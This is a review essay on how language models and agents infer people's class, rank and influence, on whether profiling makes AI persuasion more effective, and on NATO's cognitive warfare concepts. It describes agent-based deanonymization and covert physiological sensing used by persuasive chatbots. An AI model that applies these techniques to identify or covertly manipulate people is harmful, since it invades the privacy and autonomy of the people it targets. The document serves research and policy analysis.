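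In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AutoProfiler, a system in which several agents divide the work of collecting posts, extracting details and resolving contradictions. They compared it with the single-prompt method of Staab and colleagues on SynthPAI, a collection of comments by invented users with known attributes.

| Attribute | Real Reddit users, GPT-4, single prompt | Invented users, GPT-5, single prompt | Invented users, GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
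|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |

On the invented users, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 improved the single-prompt method by only two to four points on these attributes, so AutoProfiler's team of agents looked like the bigger advance. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) then compared the two methods on SynthPAI, using GPT-4o and one set of scoring rules for both, and found almost no difference. Across all eight attributes, the single prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. Some of the earlier gap may therefore have come from how strictly the researchers marked answers that were worded differently from the label. Invented users may also be easier to read than real ones, because their comments were generated to fit a profile.

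Khan and colleagues found that a few posts contain much of the evidence for these inferences. Their system lists the posts behind each inference. Given only those posts, a model recovered 58.2% of the invented users' attributes, compared with 4.9% when given the same number of randomly chosen posts. A short list makes mistakes easier to catch, because anyone can read a few comments and notice, for example, that a job attributed to the writer is their sister's.

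Writers are poor at spotting which of their posts reveal personal details. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants read short texts and said what a model could infer from each. They did worst on occupation, missing it in most of the texts that revealed it.

A model can also estimate class from material that the person didn't write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 435,000 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. The ads a person sees partly reflect what Facebook's system has learned about what they respond to. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, summarised each browsing session and then combined the summaries into a profile. Its estimates of education and employment status were better than guesses based on census data, a much harder baseline than chance, and at least as good as those of human judges.

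### Looking people up

An agent that can search the web may be able to identify a person and look up their job instead of inferring it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the data of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, then asked an agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

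Lermen and colleagues say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and people who link to their LinkedIn page clearly aren't trying to hide who they are. But once an agent has the right name, it can often find the person's employer, job title and degree in public sources. A wrong match is worse than an ordinary error because it produces a detailed, internally consistent profile of somebody else.

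Social position is a firmer basis for targeting than personality or emotion because it is easier to check. A profiler can check a guessed job title against a website or company register, or with a colleague, before acting on it, and can learn from wrong guesses. A neuroticism score exists only if the person has filled in a questionnaire, so a wrong guess about the trait may go unnoticed for years, and what a viewer felt during a speech usually leaves no trace.

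Income is harder to check because salaries are mostly private, and the class people report depends partly on how they see themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the usernames of 1,384 people on X who had reported their class in a survey. Both models' choice of low, middle or high matched the reported class more than half the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

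This is weak evidence that the models can detect class. The survey offered five answers, and the researchers merged three of them (lower middle, middle and upper middle) into one group. Most people in such surveys place themselves in one of these three, so a program that answered "middle" for everyone might have done as well or better.

### Style, speech and faces

Social classes differ on average in how they write, but the differences can be small. In *The AI Gap* (2025), chatbot prompts averaged 27.0 words among people of low socioeconomic status, 22.3 in the middle group and 18.4 in the upper group. The upper group's wording was also slightly more abstract, with an average concreteness score of 2.57 against 2.66 for the low group. The paper suggests that the groups' prompts are "easily distinguishable". The averages alone can't establish that, because anyone may write a long prompt for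 a complicated task, and the groups could overlap almost completely.

Accents are more conspicuous. *Relevance theory and the social realities of communication* cites a review of a century of research, which found that people rank ways of speaking by prestige, and that the ranking typically follows the socioeconomic standing of the groups who speak that way. This doesn't show how often listeners would be right about a particular speaker's income or education, and many people keep the accent they grew up with after their circumstances change.

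*Sounding Black*, a paper on speech and racial stereotypes, explains that the assumptions a voice triggers depend heavily on the listener's surroundings and beliefs. A model trained on listeners' judgements of class would therefore learn the views of whichever listeners the developers hired.

The evidence from photographs has a similar problem. In a smaller test by Alizadeh and colleagues, which used 27 invented accounts, neither OpenAI model could infer class from the accounts without a profile picture. But GPT-4o had generated the posts and pictures to match an assigned class, so when it guessed the class of an account with a picture, it may only have been recognising its own way of depicting rich or poor people. Real photographs do contain some economic information, as in the LinkedIn study described earlier, but it may come more from the clothes and picture quality than from the face.

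### Rank in the wording of replies

Without a staff directory, a profiler might look for rank in how people talk to each other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, studied whether people adapt their wording more to those with power over them. They ignored the topic and looked at eight kinds of function word, such as articles, prepositions and personal pronouns, which people choose with little conscious thought. For each kind, they measured how much person b echoes person a:

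C(b, a) = P(b's reply contains the kind of word, given that a's remark did) − P(b's reply contains it)

If a lawyer uses a preposition in 70% of all replies to a judge, and in 75% of replies to the judge's remarks that contain one, the lawyer's score for prepositions is 0.05. A score of zero means the judge's use of prepositions made no difference to the lawyer's.

The researchers applied this to about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 exchanges in the US Supreme Court. Lawyers echoed justices more than justices echoed lawyers, and they echoed the Chief Justice more than the other justices. They also echoed justices who would later vote against them more than those who would vote for them, which fits the idea that people adapt to those they most need to persuade.

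Wikipedia's administrators, who have special powers such as blocking other editors, echoed people more than ordinary editors did, which at first contradicted the theory. But they had echoed others even more before they were elected. People who win these elections seem to echo others a lot, and gaining power reduces the habit somewhat.

The effect is too small to reveal much about any one pair of people. The table shows how often a classifier correctly identified the higher-ranking of two people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

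| Information used | Trained and tested on Wikipedia | Trained and tested on the court | Trained on the court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing | 57.7% | 70.4% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| Function-word rates and average length | 59.2% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| All words | 51.4% | 99.5% | 45.2% | 40.1% |

Using all the words worked almost perfectly within the court, because lawyers say things like "Your Honor", but was useless on Wikipedia. Only echoing still helped in a new setting, where it added just five to seven correct answers per hundred.

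Even this small effect may not come from power. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reanalysed the same two collections and found that the effect of power on echoing vanished or reversed once they accounted for features such as the remark's length. If so, a high score may reflect how the other person talks more than it reflects deference. The second row of the table is some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the effect, since a classifier using average lengths did no better than chance in a new setting, but that was not a direct test.

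Other researchers have tried to infer a company's hierarchy from its email. *Power Networks* (2018) used a neural network that processed the messages between two people in order and predicted which of them ranked higher. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (2022) describes earlier methods that used the number of emails or the pattern of contacts. One of these methods assumed that messages flow downwards and chose the ranking that best fitted that assumption. It could rank an assistant above every director if the assistant wrote to them all to arrange meetings and got few replies.

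How much someone says is no better a guide to rank. Wikipedia editors wrote more after they were promoted, but in the Supreme Court the lawyers talked more than the justices. Anyone with a current staff list doesn't need to infer rank this way. These methods would be most useful for groups that publish no hierarchy, but the results would also be hardest to check there.

### Influence in a network

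In a network map, lines connect people who are in contact. Centrality measures how well placed a person is on that map. The simplest version counts a person's contacts. Another version, betweenness, counts how many pairs of other people are linked most directly through that person.

Suppose Sam, an assistant, talks regularly with Vera, Omar and Lena. Vera and Omar also talk to each other, and Lena talks to Petra.

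| Person | Job | Contacts | Pairs of colleagues connected through this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Director | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Omar | Manager | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Lena | Manager | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Petra | Analyst | 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Sam | Assistant | 3 | 4 of 6 |

Sam has the lowest rank but the highest centrality by both measures. Lena has no more contacts than Vera, but without her Petra would be cut off. Centrality may matter more than title to how people talk. Xu and colleagues cite work by Noble and Fernández, who found in the Wikipedia and court data that echoing was more strongly related to a person's centrality than to their formal status.

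A central person is well placed to pass things on, but may not be persuasive. The lines on the map record contact, not trust or agreement. Sam may pass on only meeting times. A social media account may have a million followers, many of whom follow it to mock it. When a central person's contacts share that person's opinions, they may have held those opinions before they met.

To find out whether Sam persuades anyone, a researcher would have to compare colleagues who heard an opinion from Sam with similar colleagues who didn't. The map may also be badly incomplete. The ministry assistant gives most of her advice in corridors, so a map drawn from email could leave out the advice that makes her important.

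### Dialect, second languages and stereotypes

Many clues to a person's class indicate only which group the person belongs to. Suppose that 30% of the people who write in a certain dialect have a degree. A model that labels all of them "no degree" will be right about 70% of them, and its overall accuracy could look respectable even though it is wrong about every graduate in the group.

Models can make the same mistake with second-language writing. A surgeon working in her third language may write short sentences with grammatical slips, and a model that associates such slips with little schooling will underestimate her education. *Relevance theory and the social realities of communication* also includes foreign accents among the low-prestige ways of speaking it describes.

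Models can also misrepresent how social classes write. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) compared texts from lower- and upper-status online communities with models' continuations of them. The lower-status communities used more words that appeared only once, perhaps because they used more slang. When the researchers told the models which class to write for, two of them, Mistral and Qwen, produced the opposite pattern. The study didn't test how models judge people, but a model that misrepresents how poorer people write may also misjudge who is poor.

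Methods that ignore content can be biased too. In the Supreme Court data, female lawyers echoed the justices more than male lawyers did, and the justices echoed male lawyers more than female ones. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected differences in power or in how men and women tend to talk. Either way, software that treats echoing as a sign of low rank would tend to place women below men in the same job.

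Public records can correct errors about a person's social position, if that person has any. A hospital may list a surgeon on its website, but a cleaner or a recent migrant may have no public record of their work or education, so a profiler has little to use except a name, a picture and a few posts. Alizadeh and colleagues found that models guessed users' demographics even when an account was suspended and only the name and picture were visible.

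## Whether knowing a person's psychology makes persuasion more effective

A persuader with an accurate profile of someone's job, politics and temperament can use it in three ways. A charity raising money after a flood might use profiles to select recipients, writing only to people who are likely to give. It might tailor the message, appealing to duty when writing to religious readers and telling secular readers how many families the money would house. Or its chatbot might change its approach during a conversation when a donor seems irritated.

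Each use needs different knowledge. To choose an audience, the charity needs to know who will respond, but not why. To tailor a message, it needs to know something about each person that affects which message will work. To adapt, it needs to estimate passing states quickly enough to act on them. Success at one use is therefore weak evidence about the others, and most experiments have tested only tailoring.

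The argument that better inference gives more influence sounds obvious, but for tailoring it rests on five premises:

1. The estimate of the person is right often enough.
2. People who differ in the estimated respect also differ in which message moves them.
3. The persuader can tell which message suits whom, and can write it.
4. The message reaches its intended readers.
5. It moves them further than the best single message for everyone would, and the effect lasts long enough to matter.

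Language models have made writing messages far cheaper, since a campaign no longer has to pay someone to write each version. They have done much less to support the other premises.

### Experiments in which tailoring worked

The best-known result in favour of psychological targeting comes from advertising. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported that ads for cosmetics and games worked better when they suited their audience's personality. Kosinski relied on these experiments when he defended the method after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that personalised systems can have undue influence.

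In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health appeals matched to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people found the matched messages significantly more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate significantly more in response to them. This directly supports the premise that psychological differences change which message works.

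In live debates, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had demographic information about the person it was debating (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). This is better evidence for personalisation than for psychological profiling, because demographic facts such as age and sex are not psychological traits. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that personalisation helped with opinions people held weakly or moderately, but not with those they held strongly.

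### Tests against a good generic message

The largest test, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller benefit. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

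The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The second trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant. The third used the same information to train a reward model, which scores possible replies for persuasiveness so that the system can send the best one. Averaged across methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real, but it is only about 5% of the effect. No single method added more than one point.

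The table compares this with other changes in the same study. The baselines differ slightly from row to row.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, in open models | 2.32 |
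| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Some of the instructions drew on psychological theories of persuasion. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions that led models to make more factual claims worked better, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. However, when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

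A later study supports the idea that models persuade mainly through the volume of information they provide. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people 4.6 points further and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. If the lead had come from reading people better, some of it should have remained when the model's messages were shorter.

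Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared tailored and generic messages more directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They asked GPT-4 to argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on schools. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one written for them using demographic and political information they had just supplied. Both kinds moved attitudes, with average effects across the experiment of about 2.5 to 4 points, but the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones.

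This null result is compatible with the small gain in the British study. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. But their result is evidence against the much larger gains that theories of customised persuasion lead people to expect.

Whether personalisation seems to work can depend on what it is compared with. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots tailored their political arguments to every participant. In a later analysis, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without tailored answers, and found no significant difference.

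Tailoring can reduce persuasion. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to judge a budget for flood barriers in an invented city, first after reading expert advice and again after talking with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Some versions of the assistant tailored their explanations by using analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and did no tailoring. Adding either tailoring or a warm tone made it less persuasive, but adding both restored its effect. The tailored versions announced that they were drawing on the person's background, which may have seemed forced, so the result may not apply to subtler tailoring.

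Defenders of psychological targeting can reasonably object that these experiments used the wrong information. Teeny and Matz, whom Yazan and colleagues cite, argue that tailoring to a fact about someone should help only if that fact matters to them psychologically, and that personality or moral values should work better than demographics. Neither large political experiment used personality scores, so neither refutes the 2024 ChatGPT results. But the British study gave models each person's own reasons for their view, which seem more relevant to an argument about that view than an extraversion score, and the gain was still small.

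A fair test of the objection would compare messages tailored to personality with the best generic message available. It would measure changes in attitude or behaviour, in a sample large enough to detect a difference of half a point. It should also include messages tailored to the wrong personality, because profilers make mistakes.

### What a wrong guess costs

In the political experiments, the models tailored messages to information that participants supplied about themselves. A covert profiler has to estimate that information, and its errors could make tailoring much less effective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a message matching a person's trait gains one point over a generic message and a mismatched one loses one point. If the profiler classifies 60% of people correctly, the average gain is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 points. At 75%, it is 0.5 points.

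More generally, if p is the share of people classified correctly, g the gain from a match and l the loss from a mismatch, then:

average gain = p × g − (1 − p) × l

On average, a tailored message persuades more than a generic one only when p is greater than l / (g + l), where p is the probability that the message matches the person's psychology, g is the persuasion gained from a match, and l is the persuasion lost from a mismatch, both relative to the generic message. If gains and losses are equal, p must be above 50%. If a mismatch loses three times as much as a match gains, p must be above 75%, and most inferences of personality from online traces are less accurate than that.

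The illustration is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts all mistakes equally. Most people assigned to the wrong half of a trait are near the middle, where a mismatch should matter less. Suppose instead that gains and losses grow in proportion to a person's distance from the average. If estimates and true scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the share of the possible gain that remains is r, the correlation between them. The table scales both versions so that perfect knowledge would gain one point on average.

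| Correlation between estimate and trait | People in the correct half | Gain if all mistakes cost the same | Gain if mistakes about average people cost less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Either way, most of the gain disappears at the accuracy typical of inferences from social media. If the British study's 0.43 points shrank in the same proportion, about 0.1 to 0.13 points would remain.

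A persuader could limit the loss by tailoring messages only for people whose estimates are extreme and sending everyone else the generic message. That would avoid many mistakes, but it would also reduce the number of people on whom tailoring could work.

There is some evidence on how targeting mistakes affect persuasion. For *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. People and GPT-4.5 had written the posts, some for a general audience and others for a particular combination of age, sex, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw generic posts, posts written for people like them, and posts written for people unlike them, and could give away up to ten cents of a bonus.

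In the first experiment, with 658 people, wrongly personalised posts raised the least money, and correctly personalised posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, correct personalisation helped and wrong personalisation did almost no harm. Participants gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus to each correctly personalised post, 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each wrongly personalised one.

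Even within the second experiment, the answer depends on the measure. Donations rose 2.6 percentage points with a match and fell 0.1 with a mismatch, so by the formula above tailoring would help even if the profiler were usually wrong. But when participants rated how persuasive GPT-4.5's posts were on a seven-point scale, the correctly personalised posts scored 4.93, the generic ones 4.94 and the wrongly personalised ones 4.55. On those figures, tailoring has no benefit at any accuracy. Donations are the better measure because they involve real money, though only ten cents.

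The wrong profiles in these experiments were also more wrong than real ones would usually be. A religious, right-leaning older man, for example, might see a post written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. Real errors would usually be partial. If a profiler got each of four such attributes right 75% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 32% of profiles would be entirely right and fewer than 1% entirely wrong. The rest would be partly right, and Caffier and colleagues did not test partly right profiles.

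### What happens on a real platform

Researchers choose what participants read in an experiment, but on a social network the company that runs it decides who sees an advertisement. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) reports live tests on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Language models wrote ads promoting a newspaper's travel article to four groups in Britain: women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults over 55. Some ads adapted their tone to the group, some added themes that might interest it, and others picked out parts of the article that suited it.

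None of these strategies significantly increased overall engagement, defined as any like, share, comment or save, and adapting the tone reduced it among older adults. The ads were tailored to age and sex rather than psychology, so the study provides little evidence about whether personality matters. Each version reached only about 480 to 820 people, so a comparison of two versions could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points.

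This experiment was also not truly randomised. Meta's testing tool divides the audience into separate groups, but within each group its system still shows the ad to the people it predicts will respond. A difference in results between two ads may therefore come from who saw them. The 2017 personality experiments also ran on Facebook, so the same doubt applies to them.

The researchers also tested how an ad's wording affected Meta's choice of audience when they set no limits on age or sex. The audience for an ad with no text was 63% male. Adding text in a style meant for women reduced that to 54%. But when they adapted the tone or themes for people over 55, that group's share of the audience fell from 14% to 8%.

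For most groups, the tailored ads still cost less per interaction than the generic ones. An advertiser could conclude from this that personalisation had made the message more convincing, when the platform may only have shown the ads to more responsive people.

### Choosing whom to address

Finding a responsive audience can be valuable even without personalising the message. The first section's example showed that a predictor with a correlation of only 0.25 can raise the share of promising people in an audience from a third to nearly 44%. If anyone could predict persuadability that well, choosing the audience might help a campaign more than personalisation, which added 5% in the British experiments. Mistakes would also cost less, since a generic message to the wrong person usually wastes only the cost of sending it.

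People who are willing to act are not necessarily persuadable. Those who already support a charity are likely to donate after an appeal, but many would have donated anyway. To make a difference, a persuader needs to find people who will act only if they get the message. As with Cambridge Analytica's ads, measuring the message's effect requires withholding it from some people at random.

In political experiments, people who disagree at the start seem to move most. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. This is partly because someone who already agrees has less room to move. The finding is also about a person's existing opinion on the issue, which a campaign can often learn from a survey without estimating anyone's personality.

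The debater study examined 14 characteristics of the listeners, including demographic, political and psychological ones. Only two significantly changed the size of the AI's lead over human persuaders. It was larger among people who agreed less with the position beforehand and among those who knew less about the issue. The study compared AI with humans rather than testing who is easiest to persuade, and a trait could make people more open to both without changing the gap between them. But it gives no sign that the AI's lead is larger with any particular personality type.

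### Adapting during a conversation

A chatbot can also respond to what a person says. In the British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people 41% and 52% further, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for six-turn conversations. When a conversation does help, it may be because the model answers objections and supplies more facts, which it can do without inferring how the person feels.

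Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether hidden bodily signals make a chatbot more persuasive. They had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after each turn. Participants learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations, in one of which the chatbot had received the measurements.

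Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale with sensing on and 2.33 with it off, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After participants learned of the sensing, the difference in ratings fell to 0.33 points and was not statistically significant. However, the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so fatigue or familiarity could also have contributed to the drop.

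The rise of 1.42 points is large, but the signals alone may not explain it. When sensing was on, the chatbot received both the measurements and an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, neither of which it received when sensing was off. The instruction could have changed how the chatbot argued even if the measurements were useless. Its style did change, with question marks in about 68% of replies when sensing was on and 92% when it was off. People may have found statements more convincing than repeated questions.

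An earlier test in the same project did separate the effect of the data from that of the instruction. Four researchers compared written replies and judged whether each showed adaptation to an emotion. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the data and the instruction, 38 when it had only the instruction, and 7 when it had only the data. The test did not measure whether the model had identified the emotion correctly or whether anyone found the replies more persuasive. Heart rate and similar signals identify emotions poorly, so the model may have been wrong about the emotion.

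The main study would have been much more informative with a condition in which the chatbot kept its instruction but received another participant's measurements. If it had been just as persuasive in that condition, the person's own signals would have contributed nothing to its persuasiveness.

Akbulut and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with two personalised versions, one that remembered earlier conversations and one that had details from a questionnaire. After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version than from the ordinary one. The version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so it differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference.

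Knowing what someone wants from a particular decision may be more useful than knowing their heart rate. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. In some games the persuader could see what the target already knew and valued, and in the rest the persuader had to ask or guess. The persuaders were people or o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, and the table shows how often they succeeded.

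| Target | o3, target's views hidden | o3, views shown | People, views hidden | People, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that chose purely by its assigned values | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People acting out assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 failed to persuade the program unless it could see the target's views, because it rarely worked them out itself. It persuaded real people about half the time without seeing their views, mostly by offering many facts and asking few questions. So a model can persuade people without understanding them well, which weakens the assumption that a model is harmless as a persuader if it is bad at inferring what people think.

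Seeing the target's views may still have helped. The rise from 43% to 94% with people's own values was large, but it is based on 23 and 18 games, and it was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues included games they had planned to exclude. The smaller rise with assigned values was not significant either. The information was also far better than a typical psychological profile, because it came from the person's own answers about what they valued in the choice at hand. If such information does make a model more persuasive, asking people for it may be the easiest way to get it.

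### Months of contact, and people in trouble

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions straight after a single message or conversation, and the effects of one conversation fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the debater study, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. Nobody knows how far the effect would fade if the same chatbot kept talking to the same person every few days.

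*Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of persuasive conversations repeated over four weeks, should help answer this question. The closest test of personalisation, by Akbulut and colleagues, lasted five days. In it, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They felt closer to it as the week went on, but personalisation did not increase this effect. People were at first less likely to take advice from the personalised chatbots, but much of that gap had closed by the end. The chatbots gave general advice and were not pushing people towards a hidden goal.

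Longer contact might have different effects. During that week, people disclosed more personal details each day, and the number rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them. Over months, such a system could build a much better profile than anyone could infer from old posts. It could also try different arguments on each person and keep those that worked, without needing an explanation of why they worked. A test would have to run for months and compare a chatbot that learns about each person with an equally persistent one that does not.

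Experiments also leave out the people a ruthless persuader might most want to find, such as those who have just lost a partner, are deep in debt or are becoming paranoid. A profile might matter most for these people because it reveals who is in trouble and when. Researchers have good reason not to test this, since they would have to seek out people in distress and try to exploit them. Most participants are paid volunteers who know they are in a study, and they usually discuss policies or products.

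Average results could miss serious harm to a small group. If tailoring moved one person in 100 by an extra 20 points and had no effect on the other 99, the average gain would be 0.2 points. That is far too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected, and about the size of the margin of error in the British study of 76,977 people.

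## Cognitive warfare in military doctrine

Military writers increasingly use "cognitive warfare" to mean more than changing people's minds, which is what most persuasion experiments measure. The term also covers making opponents hesitate, distrust genuine orders or choose badly, which an armed force can sometimes do without persuading anyone. These writers disagree about whether cognitive warfare depends on knowing much about the people it targets.

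Military documents on cognitive warfare are easy to read too much into, because much of the published writing consists of concept papers or research. Doctrine is approved guidance that forces use to plan and train. Concept papers and research programmes describe hoped-for capabilities, whereas a fielded capability is something that units have and use now.

### How the term reached NATO

*Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare*, a review of competing definitions, traces the first explicit use of the term to a thesis by Dahl at the United States Air University, though the term did not catch on. Dahl studied what had disrupted commanders' decisions in twentieth-century wars, and argued that an attacker must understand a particular command before using stress or deception against it.

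In 2020 the Innovation Hub of NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future concepts, began exploring cognitive warfare as a new form of warfare. The Hub suggested adding a "Human Domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, but NATO has not recognised it. François du Cluzel, a French officer, wrote the Hub's best-known paper on cognitive warfare. In June 2021 France hosted NATO's first scientific meeting on the subject, and later that year NATO used a competition to ask inventors for tools to assess and protect against attacks on cognition.

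NATO's *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), a report from the alliance's Chief Scientist, summarises the research that followed. By April 2025 NATO's science organisation had 20 completed, current or proposed studies, six of them open to the public. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the official position of NATO or its member governments.

Readers often overlook that disclaimer. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare*, by the retired American officers Cleveland, Brookes and Maxwell, presents the report's framing as NATO's own and urges the Pentagon to build on it. NATO's approved Cognitive Warfare Concept is a separate document. Krewson, its main architect, and Clarke, who helped write NATO's doctrine on strategic communications, defend the concept in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). They report that NATO's doctrine for psychological operations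 (PsyOps) now cites it by name.

### What the definitions include

Definitions of cognitive warfare have changed. The American scholar Frank Hoffman quotes du Cluzel's early definition in *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2025), and Deppe and Schaal quote the definition from NATO's exploratory concept in *Cognitive warfare* (2024).

| Origin | What cognitive warfare is |
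|---|---|
| Du Cluzel's early definition | Using technologies to alter people's cognition, mostly without their knowledge and consent |
| NATO exploratory concept, 2023 | Activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting cognition, to gain advantage over an adversary |
| NATO research team, 2023 | Exploiting features of cognition to disrupt, undermine, influence or modify human decisions |
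| Approved NATO concept, 2025 | The fight for cognitive superiority, through military and non-military activities that gain, maintain and protect an advantage |

The Chief Scientist's report uses the last two, along with another phrase of du Cluzel's, the "manipulation of the enemy's cognition". These definitions don't cover the same things. Training an army's own officers to recognise fake orders would count under both of the concepts, which include protecting cognition, but du Cluzel and the research team describe only attacks. Dropping signed leaflets that truthfully explain how to surrender clearly falls under the exploratory concept, but it fits badly with a definition that stresses hidden technological manipulation.

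Krewson and Clarke argue that cognitive warfare is the contest itself rather than something a state does. They count an action as part of it if the action's main purpose is to affect how people think. Bombing a bridge to convince people that their government can't protect them would count, but bombing it to cut off supplies would not, even if it frightened the population. This rule is clear for a commander, who knows the purpose of the attack, but an outside researcher would often have to guess the purpose.

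### PsyOps, information operations and strategic communication

NATO already had names for most of the activities involved in cognitive warfare. Psychological operations (PsyOps) use planned communication with approved audiences to influence their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. Information operations is a staff function that coordinates a force's information activities to affect an adversary's will, understanding and capability. Strategic communication aligns PsyOps, information operations and public affairs with the alliance's aims.

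Krewson and Clarke give the example of a force that bombards enemy soldiers while telling them that their commanders have abandoned them. PsyOps specialists write and deliver the messages. Information operations staff choose the intended effect and time the bombardment to make the abandonment feel real. Strategic communication governs whether the force should do this. They describe cognitive warfare as the fight in which all three take part.

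According to the Chief Scientist's report, cognitive warfare differs from these older activities in that it can use any means, isn't only a military matter, and often aims to create chaos below the threshold of armed conflict. It also need not have specific audiences or objectives, and those who conduct it need not know what change in behaviour will result.

Several of these differences amount to dropping a PsyOps requirement. PsyOps planners have to name an audience and an objective. Without these, or an expected result, nobody can tell whether an operation failed. This description of cognitive warfare may fit what some of NATO's adversaries do, but it would be a poor basis for planning an operation or judging a tool.

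The point about audiences also weakens the assumption that cognitive warfare depends on individual profiles. In 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Russia responded with dozens of conflicting explanations. Krewson and Clarke think the aim was to make people feel that the truth was unknowable. Such a campaign can give everyone the same contradictions, whatever their personality.

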